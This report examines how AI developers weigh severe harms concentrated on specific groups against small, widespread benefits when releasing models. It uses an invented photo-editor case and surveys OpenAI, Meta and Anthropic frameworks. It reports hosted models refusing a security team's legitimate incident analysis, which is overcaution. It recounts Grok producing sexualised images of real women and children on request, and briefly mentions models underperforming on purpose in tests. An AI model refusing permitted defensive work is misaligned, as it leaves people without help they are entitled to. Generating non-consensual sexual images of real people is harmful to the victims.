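# Weighing harms concentrated on specific groups against diffuse benefits in AI model release decisions

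## The release decision and the groups it affects

A release decision is a developer's choice about who may use a new AI model, or a new ability of an existing one, and on what terms. Most releases help many people a little. Some also do grave harm to a much smaller number of people who share a characteristic such as sex, age, illness or a weak position in society. Developers, regulators and philosophers disagree about how to weigh the small gains against the grave harm, and some of that disagreement remains even when they all accept the same figures.

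This section uses an invented case, with invented numbers, to compare the methods. A company in a country of 300 million people has built a model that edits photographs. It is considering publishing the model's weights, the numerical parameters set in training that determine what the model does, so that anyone can download and run it. Over one year, 50 million people would use the editor, and each would gain $20 from it. Some users would edit photographs of 75,000 girls and young women, all from a group of 3 million, to make sexual images of them. Of these victims, 45,000 would have been targeted with existing tools anyway, so the release adds 30,000. This example assumes a loss of $25,000 to each victim. The company could also publish a filtered version, which is slightly worse at editing photographs but much harder to abuse.

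| | No release | Filtered open weights | Unrestricted open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | none | 50 million | 50 million |
| Gain per user | none | $18 | $20 |
| Victims of existing tools in any case | 45,000 | 45,000 | 45,000 |
| Victims the release adds | none | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Loss per added victim | none | $25,000 | $25,000 |

People disagree about whether such a loss can sensibly be given a dollar figure, and the figure here is stipulated. The one-year horizon is also stipulated, and it makes open weights look a little better than they should, because the files will still be in circulation in year two.

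### What the developer can choose

People often argue about release as if it were a switch between open and closed. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, laid out six levels of access instead, from fully closed to fully open, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use seven. Those scales track how much of a system the developer gives away. For weighing harms a shorter list is enough. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, an economic model of release, compares four policies, and adding the choice not to release at all makes five release options:

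1. No release. The developer keeps the model to itself.
2. Hosted access. The model stays on the developer's servers, and people reach it through an app or a programming interface (API).
3. Selected users first. A chosen set of recipients gets the model early, to look for faults or prepare defences, and wider release follows.
4. Filtered or safeguarded open weights. Anyone can download the model, but the developer has kept harmful material out of its training data (filtering) or has trained it to refuse harmful requests (safeguarding).
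5. Unrestricted open weights. Anyone can download the model, and little or nothing stands in the way of abuse.

Enabling a new ability in a hosted product, such as letting an existing chatbot edit photographs of real people, is a capability release and belongs under hosted access.

In practice, the "selected users first" option covers very different release plans. OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over about nine months in 2019, while Moonshot, a Chinese developer, put its Kimi K3 model online in July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. A staged plan can also fail. Stability AI planned to host its image generator Stable Diffusion for a while before publishing it, but according to Solaiman the weights leaked after twelve days.

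Filtering and safeguarding share a line on the list, but they differ in how well they resist tampering. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful examples from the training data can be ten times as effective against later tampering as defences added after training, though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities. The $2 that each user loses under the filtered version represents that loss. Safeguards that a skilled person can remove still have some value. In Commey's model, they do nothing against a sophisticated attacker but deter many casual ones. If most of the photo editor's abusers are casual, deterring them would address a large part of the problem.

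### Why open weights are a different kind of choice

Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that a model's host can check who its users are, limit how much they generate and block them at any time. If the company hosted its photo editor and learned in March that people were using it on pictures of their classmates, it could switch the feature off that month.

A developer that publishes the weights gives up all of that. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a US government report to the President, describes three consequences. Users can customise the model in ways the developer never planned, they can run it on their own machines, and the developer can no longer control or see what they do. Each has benefits. For example, a hospital can run a model locally without sending patient data to anyone, but the same privacy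 protects a person making sexual images of a neighbour.

Open-weight models also come with "no undo button", as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary*, so the developer cannot reverse its decision. Websites that distribute models can take a file down, which Bengio and colleagues think is a significant barrier to many casual abusers, but this does not remove copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. When a host fixes a fault in a model, it fixes it for everyone, whereas improved open weights protect people only if downstream users adopt them, and users who want the fault will keep the old version.

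A developer can open a closed model later but cannot close it again once the weights are out. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of open-weight risk. Waiting also does permanent harm, because people never recover the benefits they would have had in the meantime, but the developer can stop further losses by releasing the model when it notices the mistake.

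Two image generators from 2022 show how much the release decision may matter. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers, while Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion with a licence and a content filter that any downloader could disable. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual images of particular people without their consent, but derivatives of Stable Diffusion became effective tools for making such images, mostly of women and girls. OpenAI had also filtered sexual material out of its training data, whereas Stability AI had trained on loosely curated material from the internet, so the comparison does not separate the effect of hosting from the effect of filtering. How much filtering achieves once the weights are public is a separate question, so filtered open weights need to be considered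 as a separate option.

Anyone may download Kimi K3, one of the largest models, but the download is of no direct use to most people because Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run it. Small models don't need such hardware. Solaiman and colleagues mention a reduced version of a DeepSeek reasoning model that runs on a personal computer.

### Concentrated harm and diffuse benefit

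A *concentrated harm* is a serious loss that falls mostly on members of one narrow population. A *diffuse benefit* is a small gain spread over a very large number of people. The *affected group* is the population whose members are much more likely than others to suffer the harm. In the example, that means all 3 million girls and young women, including the great majority whom nobody will target that year.

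"Concentrated" runs together three features that can come apart, and people who object to a release may have any one of them in mind.

Severity is how much each victim loses. Suppose a fault in the photo editor leaked bank details and cost 30,000 people, scattered at random across the country, $25,000 each. Each loss would be as large as before, but no specific group would be affected.

Predictability concerns who suffers. An update that made a dictation tool slightly worse for people who stammer would have entirely predictable losers, though each would lose very little. A related old puzzle is about the difference between identifiable and statistical victims. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) imagines a chemical that gives 5 people in 1,000 a liver cancer that almost nobody else gets, and a second that raises the number of leukaemia cases in 1,000 people from about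 10 to about 15. Each chemical has five victims, but only the liver cancer victims can be identified, because nobody can tell which five of the fifteen leukaemia patients would otherwise have stayed well. Societies spend far more on people they can identify, and Hansson finds this preference hard to defend, since the suffering seems to be the same. Cohen, Daniels and Eyal (2015) write in *Identified Versus Statistical Lives* that the preference extends to whole groups that people recognise as being at high risk.

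The photo editor falls between Hansson's two chemicals. Anyone can name the affected group in advance, but of the 75,000 girls and women who will have images made of them, nobody will ever know which 30,000 the release added. The company therefore can't tell a victim whether she would have been spared if it had held the model back.

Releases also differ in whether the people they harm share in the benefits. A medical chatbot that harms some patients also helps patients, and a patient who knows the odds might accept them for her own sake. The photo editor offers its victims almost no benefit. If girls and young women used it at the national rate of one in six, half a million of them would gain $20 each, and a victim who used it would still be $24,980 worse off.

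Hansson later built a method around this last feature in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018). The method first sorts people into the risk-exposed, the beneficiaries and the decision-makers, allowing one person to hold several roles, and then looks for ethically troubling combinations. The girl in the example is exposed, gains little or nothing and has no say in the decision, while the company decides, profits and mostly faces different risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 specialists how vulnerable various parties are to the risks of AI, and they typically rated developers in the middle of the scale or a little above it. The survey ties those ratings to lawsuits, lost reputation and regulation, and contrasts these with the direct harms that users and outsiders bear.

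### Who is in the affected group, and who loses if nothing is released

Affected groups come in three main kinds:

- People whom other users target, like the girls and young women in the example.
- Vulnerable users of the product itself, such as a teenager with an eating disorder who asks a chatbot for dieting advice.
- Third parties who cannot afford defences, such as a small clinic whose network criminals can now probe with a capable model.

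The user who targets a group may be an institution. *AI Harmonics* (2025) cites the Dutch welfare case, in which a risk prediction system wrongly marked thousands of families as childcare-benefit frauds, causing financial losses and unequal treatment.

Withholding a model also leaves some people worse off, and a fair review counts them by the same rules. In the example, 50 million people each go without $20. Losses in real cases are usually more serious. Bengio and colleagues warn that without open weights, communities in poorer regions risk exclusion from the benefits of AI. They add that outside developers adapt open models for groups that include speakers of minority languages.

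In computer security, Commey argues that withholding a model delays only those who have no other way to get a similar one. A state agency or a well-funded criminal group may steal the weights, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign model, while a small defender often can do none of these. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with hosted commercial models, but the evidence contained real attack commands, and the models refused because their safeguards mistook the request for an attack. The team instead used an open-weight model on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. This is one company's account of one incident, so it doesn't show how often such refusals happen, but it does show that a safeguard can block the people it is meant to protect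 when they need help responding to an attack.

Either releasing or withholding a model may seriously harm a small group. For example, if a hospital's security team cannot get a tool that its attackers already have, withholding the tool concentrates harm on the hospital's patients. A reviewer who considers only the people harmed by release will overlook these patients.

### The question, and the steps towards an answer

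The 30,000 added victims of the unrestricted photo editor lose $750 million in total. A hypothetical second editor has the same users and the same gains, but costs each of the country's 300 million inhabitants $2.50, perhaps through slightly higher electricity bills. That also comes to $750 million. A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, so both editors get the same result. Should it matter that the first editor's losses are concentrated on a small group?

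Many people will say that concentrated harm should count for more than the same total spread across many people, but they may mean different things. Some may mean that taking $25,000 from one person hurts far more than taking $2.50 from each of ten thousand people. Those totals are equal only in dollars, and valuing the losses by how much they hurt would correct the mistake. A stronger claim is that concentration matters even when the harms are valued correctly, because no sum of trifling gains can justify ruining somebody, or because nobody may impose more than a certain risk on another person. A reviewer who accepts only the first claim needs better weights, while one who accepts the stronger claim needs a limit on when harms and benefits can be added together.

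No shared rulebook settles this. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for when a developer should open an advanced model, and note that one company can freely publish what another considers too dangerous. A reviewer therefore has to work through the judgement in order:

1. Check which harms the developer's own release framework counts, and whether the harm in question is among them.
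2. Find out who is harmed, how many they are and how badly each one fares, under release and under withholding.
3. Estimate the marginal risk, meaning the harm that the release adds to what existing tools would have caused anyway, separately for each group.
4. Put values on the gains and losses and add them up.
5. Test the result against any ceiling on the risk that one person or group may bear.
6. Decide whether the small benefits may be added together against the grave harm at all.
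7. Choose among the five release options, and settle what the developer owes to those it leaves worse off.
8. Settle who has the authority to make the judgement, and write down the grounds, including what would reopen the decision.

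## Which harms developers' release frameworks count

Several large AI developers publish frameworks that list the dangers they test new models for and the results that would stop or delay a release. A reviewer should read the developer's framework first, because it already sets much of the procedure for any harm it covers. If the framework leaves a harm out, a model can pass every test without anyone having considered the people that harm would affect.

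The photo editor would pass under developers' release frameworks, which leave out its victims for several reasons, including the size of the harm.

### How a framework turns a catastrophe into a test

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026) starts from a catastrophic outcome, such as a cheap cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties or a significant financial loss. Meta's staff, sometimes with outside experts, write threat scenarios, which are chains of events that could lead to that outcome. They work out which abilities a model would need to contribute, then test for them. A model that solves fewer than 75% of the simple hacking exercises in every category, with ten tries at each exercise, stays in the lowest risk class. A better model moves on to harder exercises, such as breaking into a company-sized network without setting off its alarms.

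The definition of catastrophe therefore determines which abilities Meta looks for, but no step in the procedure estimates how many people a release will hurt. That may be reasonable for a biological weapon, since one capable user could be enough to cause a catastrophe. The harm from the photo editor depends on how many people abuse its ordinary abilities and whom they target, which a test of those abilities won't show.

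How much the model must contribute also matters. Meta's 2025 version used the phrase "uniquely enable", meaning that the outcome would not happen without the model. The main test now is whether the model could "substantially contribute", meaning that it is a material factor. The newer wording can cover a model that is one of several tools used, like the photo editor.

These frameworks apply only to models within their scope. Meta's covers highly capable general-purpose models. They must also be likely to set a new high in one of the dangerous areas, match a model already found dangerous there, or have taken at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Tse and colleagues, from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, wrote a framework for open-weight models. It also covers only general-purpose models near the frontier, to avoid burdening the many smaller open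 projects, and recommends lighter measures for releases well below the frontier. But a model does not have to be near the frontier to be good at making sexual images of real people. Derivatives of the image generator Stable Diffusion became effective tools for this, and Stable Diffusion was not a general-purpose model.

A stand-alone photo editor would be out of scope for the same reason, however many people it harmed. From here on, this report assumes that the editor is one function of a large general-purpose model that is in scope, to test whether the editor's harms would meet the harm thresholds.

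### How large and how sudden the harm must be

OpenAI has two frameworks with very different figures for severe harm. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls a harm "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, uses figures of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage or losses, "arising from a single incident". Those figures come from California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. OpenAI gives them as one kind of severe harm, so it could count others, but it attaches no number to the others.

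Meta sets no figure and defines an outcome as catastrophic if its effects would be large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no general figure either. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and handles the statutory thresholds in separate documents. The policy is more specific about new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, where the threshold concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July 2026 and was still the newest that Anthropic (2026) listed on 2 December.

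A harm can be large enough and still not count. Meta considers only risks that meet all four of these criteria:

1. Plausible. Meta can trace a causal path to the outcome and simulate at least part of it.
2. Catastrophic, in the sense above.
3. Net new. Nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, or that cheaply, with existing tools and without general-purpose AI.
4. Instantaneous or irremediable. People feel the effects at once, or no feasible remedy exists.

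Meta accepts that some catastrophic harms will fail this test because they unfold gradually or can be partly repaired. It calls these harms serious and leaves them to other safety and integrity processes. OpenAI drew on Meta's list for its Preparedness Framework and added a requirement that it be able to measure the relevant capability. These criteria work fairly well for identifying risks that make sense to test for before release, but they also tend to exclude harms that build up one victim at a time.

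Each framework then lists the areas of catastrophic risk it covers. Chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that escapes human control recur across the frameworks. Tse and colleagues draw red lines, meaning outcomes they consider unacceptable, in five areas: cyber offence, biological threats, chemical safety, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control.

Manipulation, one of the four areas in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, comes closest to the harms that individual people suffer. The framework is also the public summary of the company's safety framework under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. OpenAI is concerned with influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to sway the public. That focus leaves out a chatbot that encourages a teenager with an eating disorder to stop eating, which distorts her behaviour but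 is not part of a campaign. It also leaves out the making of sexual images, which is not meant to sway anyone. OpenAI has no settled risk tiers for manipulation. It believes that monitoring after deployment may suit such risks better than testing beforehand, but a developer that publishes weights cannot rely on such monitoring.

| Framework | Harm that counts | How separate losses add up | Place of benefits | Does the threshold depend on who is harmed? |
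|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | The definition has no single-incident limit | No deployment at the "High" threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | No |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion | The figures apply to one incident | OpenAI judges the remaining risk by scale and probability of harm, in light of its safeguards | No |
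| Meta | Large-scale, devastating, potentially irreversible effects | No general rule, but one outcome adds up losses from scams | Meta considers them, but they do not raise the risk limit | No |
| Anthropic | The most severe potential harms, with no general figure | No general rule | They must justify the risks | No |
| Tse and colleagues | Red lines in five areas | Exposure against the resilience of society as a whole | Developers weigh added benefit against added risk | Only through the setting, which includes user demographics |

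### Thirty thousand incidents and no catastrophe

The unrestricted photo editor adds 30,000 victims in a year, each with a loss of $25,000. The single-incident rule counts each case separately, and $25,000 is one forty-thousandth of the $1 billion threshold. Even if abusers targeted all 3 million girls and young women in the affected group, causing $75 billion in losses, no single incident would exceed $25,000.

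People do not usually use "incident" to mean a release, though one could argue that the release counts as one because that single act led to all the later harms. The photo editor would then cross the $1 billion line after sixteen months. But it is doubtful whether a figure for property damage and losses covers what these victims suffer.

The rule counts only harm that happens in a single event, so it can miss harm concentrated on one narrow group. An attack that cost a listed company $1.1 billion would count, even if the loss were spread across a million shareholders at $1,100 each. If sixty teenagers died over a year after following a chatbot's dieting advice, their deaths would not count, despite exceeding the threshold of fifty, because each death would be a separate incident.

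There are practical reasons for such a rule. Investigators can usually determine when one large attack happened and what caused it. Thousands of small cases have many causes, and somebody would have to decide which cases to attribute to the model. Nobody could do this case by case for the photo editor, but an analyst could estimate the total from surveys or complaints, so the difficulty of attributing individual cases does not justify leaving the total out.

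The Preparedness Framework could more plausibly cover the photo editor, because its definition of severe harm doesn't require a single incident. The photo editor falls far short of the financial threshold, since $750 million is less than 1% of even $100 billion. It might meet the threshold for people harmed, since 30,000 is certainly "thousands", but that depends on whether having sexual images made of you is a "grave injury", a term that OpenAI doesn't define where it sets the threshold.

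The other criteria are easier to meet than one might expect. The causal path is clear, testers can measure how readily the model makes such images, victims feel the harm immediately, and nobody can recall every copy. To decide whether a harm is "net new", OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in about 2021, excluding frontier AI. The 45,000 people whom abusers would have targeted anyway are victims of today's tools, some of which may rely on recent AI, so some of those cases might also count as new against the 2021 baseline.

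So a reviewer could reasonably argue that this harm meets OpenAI's criteria, but OpenAI has not treated it that way. The Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and it lists five more areas for research, such as nuclear threats and models that underperform on purpose in tests. None of these categories concerns sexual abuse.

Meta's framework does add up separate losses in its third cybersecurity outcome, which is large-scale casualties or significant financial loss through scams, fraud and extortion. No single fraud has to be large. Meta describes software that runs tens of thousands of false accounts at once, picks out victims, wins their trust and moves their money. It groups this harm with attacks on critical systems. The total loss must be "significant", but Meta does not say how much that is.

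Because extortion is on that list, harm to one victim of the photo editor could count while harm to another doesn't. If a criminal ring uses the images to blackmail girls for money, the girls' payments could count towards the fraud outcome, but if a classmate passes the same kind of image round a school, nothing counts. Even for a girl who is blackmailed, the money may well be the smaller part of what she loses. Meta's example shows that a catastrophic-risk framework can sum small cases when the developer decides to, so developers need a separate reason for not summing these.

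### Attackers in four grades, victims in none

The frameworks describe in some detail the people who might cause harm. Meta separates low-, moderate- and high-skilled attackers. OpenAI distinguishes a novice with basic technical training from an expert. Tse and colleagues use four grades, from ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools to groups with resources comparable to a developer's. They also point out that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and post the result for ordinary users to download. Most people who abused the photo editor would probably get it this way.

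The frameworks do not give victims the same treatment. They describe them as thousands of people, as individuals or organisations, or as society. This is understandable for the catastrophes the frameworks are meant to address. If an engineered pandemic threatens everyone, how the harm is distributed seems much less important than how large it is.

In the open-weight framework, Tse and colleagues weigh the danger of a release against societal resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from the harm. A model that is acceptable in a country with strong cyber defences might therefore be unacceptable in one without them. But resilience also varies within a country. A nation with good digital education and a capable police force may still do little to help a fifteen-year-old whose classmates are sharing a fake image of her. If a reviewer assesses resilience for the country as a whole,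 the result will mostly reflect the 297 million people outside the affected group. The framework would need only a small change to have reviewers assess the resilience of the people who would be harmed.

Its warning about cumulative risk applies more directly. Small increases in risk can add up over successive releases even when each looks acceptable alone, so Tse and colleagues want developers to review the total periodically. Suppose five companies each release an editor that adds 30,000 victims in the same group of 3 million people. Each company assesses only its own release, but the group bears all 150,000 additional cases. Whether to cap the risk any one person faces is a separate question.

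### Where the benefits come in

Under OpenAI's and Meta's frameworks, a model's benefits cannot justify exceeding the risk limit. OpenAI will not deploy a model at its "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently minimised the risk, and this condition does not mention benefits. Meta requires safeguards that bring a high-risk model down to its lowest risk class. Meta describes measuring benefits as an imperfect science, because they emerge over time and many are hard to express in dollars. It uses them mainly to choose safeguards that reduce the risk without destroying what made the model worth building.

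Anthropic has moved towards weighing benefits against risks. According to GovAI's analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy required safeguards to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic made this change because, it says, if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. The company now publishes regular risk reports, in which it must explain whether and why the benefits justify the risks.

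Anthropic has remained willing to stop since the change. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up.

A rule that benefits must exceed costs for the world at large resembles the Kaldor-Hicks test because under both it doesn't matter who gains and who loses. In the example, the rule would allow the release of the unrestricted photo editor, which has $1,000 million of gains and $750 million of losses.

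In practice the result could be more lopsided than that, because the comparison may include a wider range of benefits than harms. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misaligned AI, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Benefits are not restricted in this way. If a developer counts $20 for each of 50 million users as a benefit to the world, but counts a harm only when it is catastrophic, the photo editor shows gains of $1,000 million and no losses. A reviewer can avoid this by insisting that the developer count both ordinary gains and ordinary harms, or neither.

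It is hard for outsiders to follow how Anthropic weighs risks against benefits. Its February 2026 risk report has about four pages on the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier company, including informing the world about AI and making safer practices practical for others, but less than a page on the overall risk assessment and the risk-benefit determination combined. According to the trading site Webull, Anthropic said later that year that its models still passed a "societal cost-benefit test".

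Anthropic's separate *Public Benefit Report* (2026) covers what people gain in more detail, though mostly through examples. The World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, down from as much as a day. A worker in Colombia spent time one Tuesday cooking with their mother instead of finishing tasks. The worker's free time is a diffuse benefit if millions of users gain something like it. The faster Ebola report may be a large benefit to a small, vulnerable group, and a reviewer would want to count it that way. The foreword presents the two examples together without adding up the benefits, which is reasonable in a foreword but would not be enough for a release decision.

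Tse and colleagues also tell developers to weigh the added risk of openness against its added benefit. They sort the benefits into outside scrutiny, research, wider adoption and the spread of power beyond a few firms and countries, but don't assign them values. They expect different developers to reach different conclusions about the same model, depending on how much risk each will tolerate. This is uncomfortable when a harm is concentrated on a specific group, because the developer decides how much risk to tolerate and the group bears it.

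### What the high bar leaves to other processes

In a footnote to its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI anticipates the complaint that its threshold is too high. It says that a high bar ensures the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their magnitude, and that its wider safety work addresses many lesser harms. Anthropic similarly points to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts, and Meta points to a mandatory company-wide risk review for new launches.

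Setting a high threshold is a sensible way to divide the work. Few specialists can test a model for help with biological weapons, and a catastrophe is too harmful to allow even once in order to learn from it. A team that also had to assess school bullying, investment scams and bad medical advice might do all of it badly. A high threshold also doesn't mean that the company approves of everything below it.

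The reply depends, however, on other processes to weigh the remaining harms, and the frameworks offer little evidence of how they do it. For biological weapons, Meta's document gives an illustrative minimum of 80% refusals or safe answers on a named test, and 40% under each of a set of typical attacks. It also promises public reports on the results. For the general review of new launches, it says only that the review must demonstrate that risks are "sufficiently mitigated". It doesn't specify how many victims that allows, or whether victims in one group count differently from victims spread across the population.

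A usage policy can forbid users from making sexual images of children, without exception, but it does not limit how many violations the developer may accept when it decides on a release. The company behind the photo editor could ban all 30,000 added cases in its terms of use and still publish the model knowing that they would occur. A limit on release would have to be a separate rule, for instance that the company will not publish an image model until testers have tried and failed to make sexual images of real people with it.

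For catastrophic risks, developers already set limits that work roughly like vetoes. If a model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold in a tracked area, the company halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The framework by Tse and colleagues calls for suspending or postponing a release whenever the model crosses a red line. Better safeguards or a new evaluation can lift these restrictions, but while they hold, no quantity of small benefits outweighs them. These developers therefore already accept that some harms should not be weighed against benefits. They apply this idea to mass death and loss of control, and a reviewer may ask why they don't extend it to other harms.

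Relying on later safeguards is workable for a hosted product, but a developer that releases open weights loses most of them. Tse and colleagues note that anyone can also remove the labels that mark an image as AI-made, and that restrictions on use do not reliably carry over when someone uploads a modified copy of the model. If the photo editor's weights are public and a girl complains to the developer about an image of her, the developer cannot respond by closing the account of the person who made it.

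## Finding out who is harmed, how many and how badly

Ready-made figures rarely exist for a harm that a release framework leaves out, so the reviewer has to compile them. The reviewer must first decide which groups to report separately, which population to divide by, how long a period to cover and what counts as one case. These choices can make the same harm look negligible to one honest reviewer and alarming to another.

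### Choosing the group, the denominator and the period

How a harm happens usually shows who is exposed to it. People abuse the photo editor by making sexual images from photographs of real people, so most victims will be girls and young women. If a chatbot tends to agree with whatever its users believe, the people most at risk are probably those who have a psychotic illness or are close to developing one. The reviewer should list these groups before looking at any figures, along with the groups that would lose most if the developer held the model back.

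The choice of denominator can change a reported risk a hundredfold. The unrestricted photo editor adds 30,000 victims in a year, which is 1 in 10,000 of the country's 300 million people and 1 in 100 of the 3 million in the affected group.

| Population | People | Added yearly risk, unrestricted weights | Added yearly risk, filtered weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole country | 300 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
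| Girls and young women in the affected group | 3 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Everyone else | 297 million | none | none |

Both figures for the unrestricted editor are correct, but nobody in the country faces a risk of 1 in 10,000. Three million people face a risk of 1 in 100 and the rest face none. The reviewer should also report the group's total risk, because existing tools already harm 45,000 of its members a year. The release raises the group's total yearly risk from 1.5% to 2.5%, or 1 in 40.

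An average over the affected group can also hide people at higher risk. Suppose 600,000 of the 3 million are still at secondary school, and 18,000 of the added victims are among them. Their added risk is 3%, compared with 0.5% for the others. It makes sense to keep dividing a group as long as there is reason to expect the risk to differ within it and there are enough cases to measure the difference.

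Dividing people without such a reason produces groups drawn after the fact. In the extreme case, the group is the 30,000 added victims themselves, and its risk is 100%. Chance can also make some groups look unusually at risk. Suppose the 3 million attended 10,000 schools and colleges, 300 at each, and abusers picked their victims at random. The average school would have three added victims, but about 38 schools would have nine or more by chance alone. Someone could pick out those schools afterwards and present them as places where the editor is three times as dangerous. Real abuse does cluster, since one boy with the editor may target half his class, so some schools with high counts would be genuinely more dangerous. Checking whether a school's count is also high the next year helps to distinguish these schools from those with high counts by chance.

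Risk also builds up from year to year. If the added risk stayed at 1% a year, a girl's total added risk between her thirteenth and eighteenth birthdays would be almost 5%.

The reviewer also needs to report how badly people are harmed alongside how many are harmed. In the example, every victim loses $25,000, but in a real population that figure would be an average. Perhaps 27,000 of the victims see the image disappear within days and lose the equivalent of $5,000 each, while 3,000 leave school or pay a blackmailer and lose the equivalent of $205,000 each. The total is still $750 million, but those 3,000 people bear 82% of it.

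### The Grok episode: millions of images, an unknown number of people

In late December 2025, users began misusing a capability that Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had released in its chatbot, Grok. They asked Grok's account on the social network X to undress women and children in real photographs. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, an analysis for the *New York Times*, that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

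To estimate how many of the images were sexual, they ran two AI models over 525,000 of them, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the CCDH's AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sample as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok made.

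Much of the gap between 1.8 and 3 million comes from definitions. The CCDH included men and children, and it counted anyone in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, so Musk's bikini picture seems to qualify. A third sample points towards the lower share for women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined more than 20,000 images and found that 53% showed people in minimal attire and 81% of those people appeared to be women, so roughly 43% of all the images appeared to show women in minimal attire.

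The CCDH extrapolated its estimate for children, more than 23,000 images, from 101 images in its sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. That range assumes the classifier judged every age correctly, which is hard to do from a picture of someone near eighteen.

None of these figures is a count of victims. SpaceDaily pointed out that the CCDH did not say how many images users had made without the consent of the person shown, and nobody has published a count of the people in them. Conger and colleagues mention that the forum Mr. Deepfakes, at its peak in 2023, hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people, about eleven each. At the same ratio, 1.8 million images would mean some 160,000 women. But there is no good reason to expect the same ratio on X, where some users altered pictures of celebrities, perhaps thousands of times, and others targeted ordinary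 people who may appear only once. A reviewer who entered "3 million" in the row for victims could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred.

The episode is better evidence about speed. Grok's output of images rose fourteenfold within days of a change in how people used it. X limited image creation to paying users on 8 January, which cut the numbers significantly, and then stopped users from prompting the account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* dates the second restriction to 14 January and says the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed real people. Because X intervened, the nine bad days can't sensibly be scaled up to a year, which would give 73 million sexualised images of women. Nobody could have restricted an open-weight model in this way, though it would also have lacked an account on a large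 social network to publish its images automatically.

### Counting tools and files

People adapt published image generators into variants, which are modified versions tuned for a particular purpose, such as depicting one real person, and share them online, where researchers can study them. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examined the metadata of thousands of these variants on two popular repositories, Hugging Face and Civitai. The study focused on variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, another family of image generators, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*. *Researchers*, a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the study found nearly 35,000 downloadable variants on one platform and almost 15 million downloads since late 2022, and that 96%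 of the deepfake models targeted identifiable women.

The 96% is strong evidence about which group is exposed, but the other two numbers are weaker evidence about harm. One person may download forty variants and use none, while another may make thousands of images with one. Several variants may also depict the same actress. A girl whose classmate uploads her photograph to a general-purpose tool doesn't appear in this data, because nobody needed to build a variant of her.

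The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds child sexual abuse material and has it taken down. Its analysts assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as criminal in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). At the same pace, the full-year total would be 12,620, nearly three times the 2025 figure.

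The 2025 baseline is a little uncertain. Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) gives 4,512 images, while the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives 4,586, about 1% of all the abuse images the IWF recorded that year. Including videos changes the baseline more, and the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) gives a combined total of 8,029. The half-year figure covers only still images (InternetUA, *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році*, 2026).

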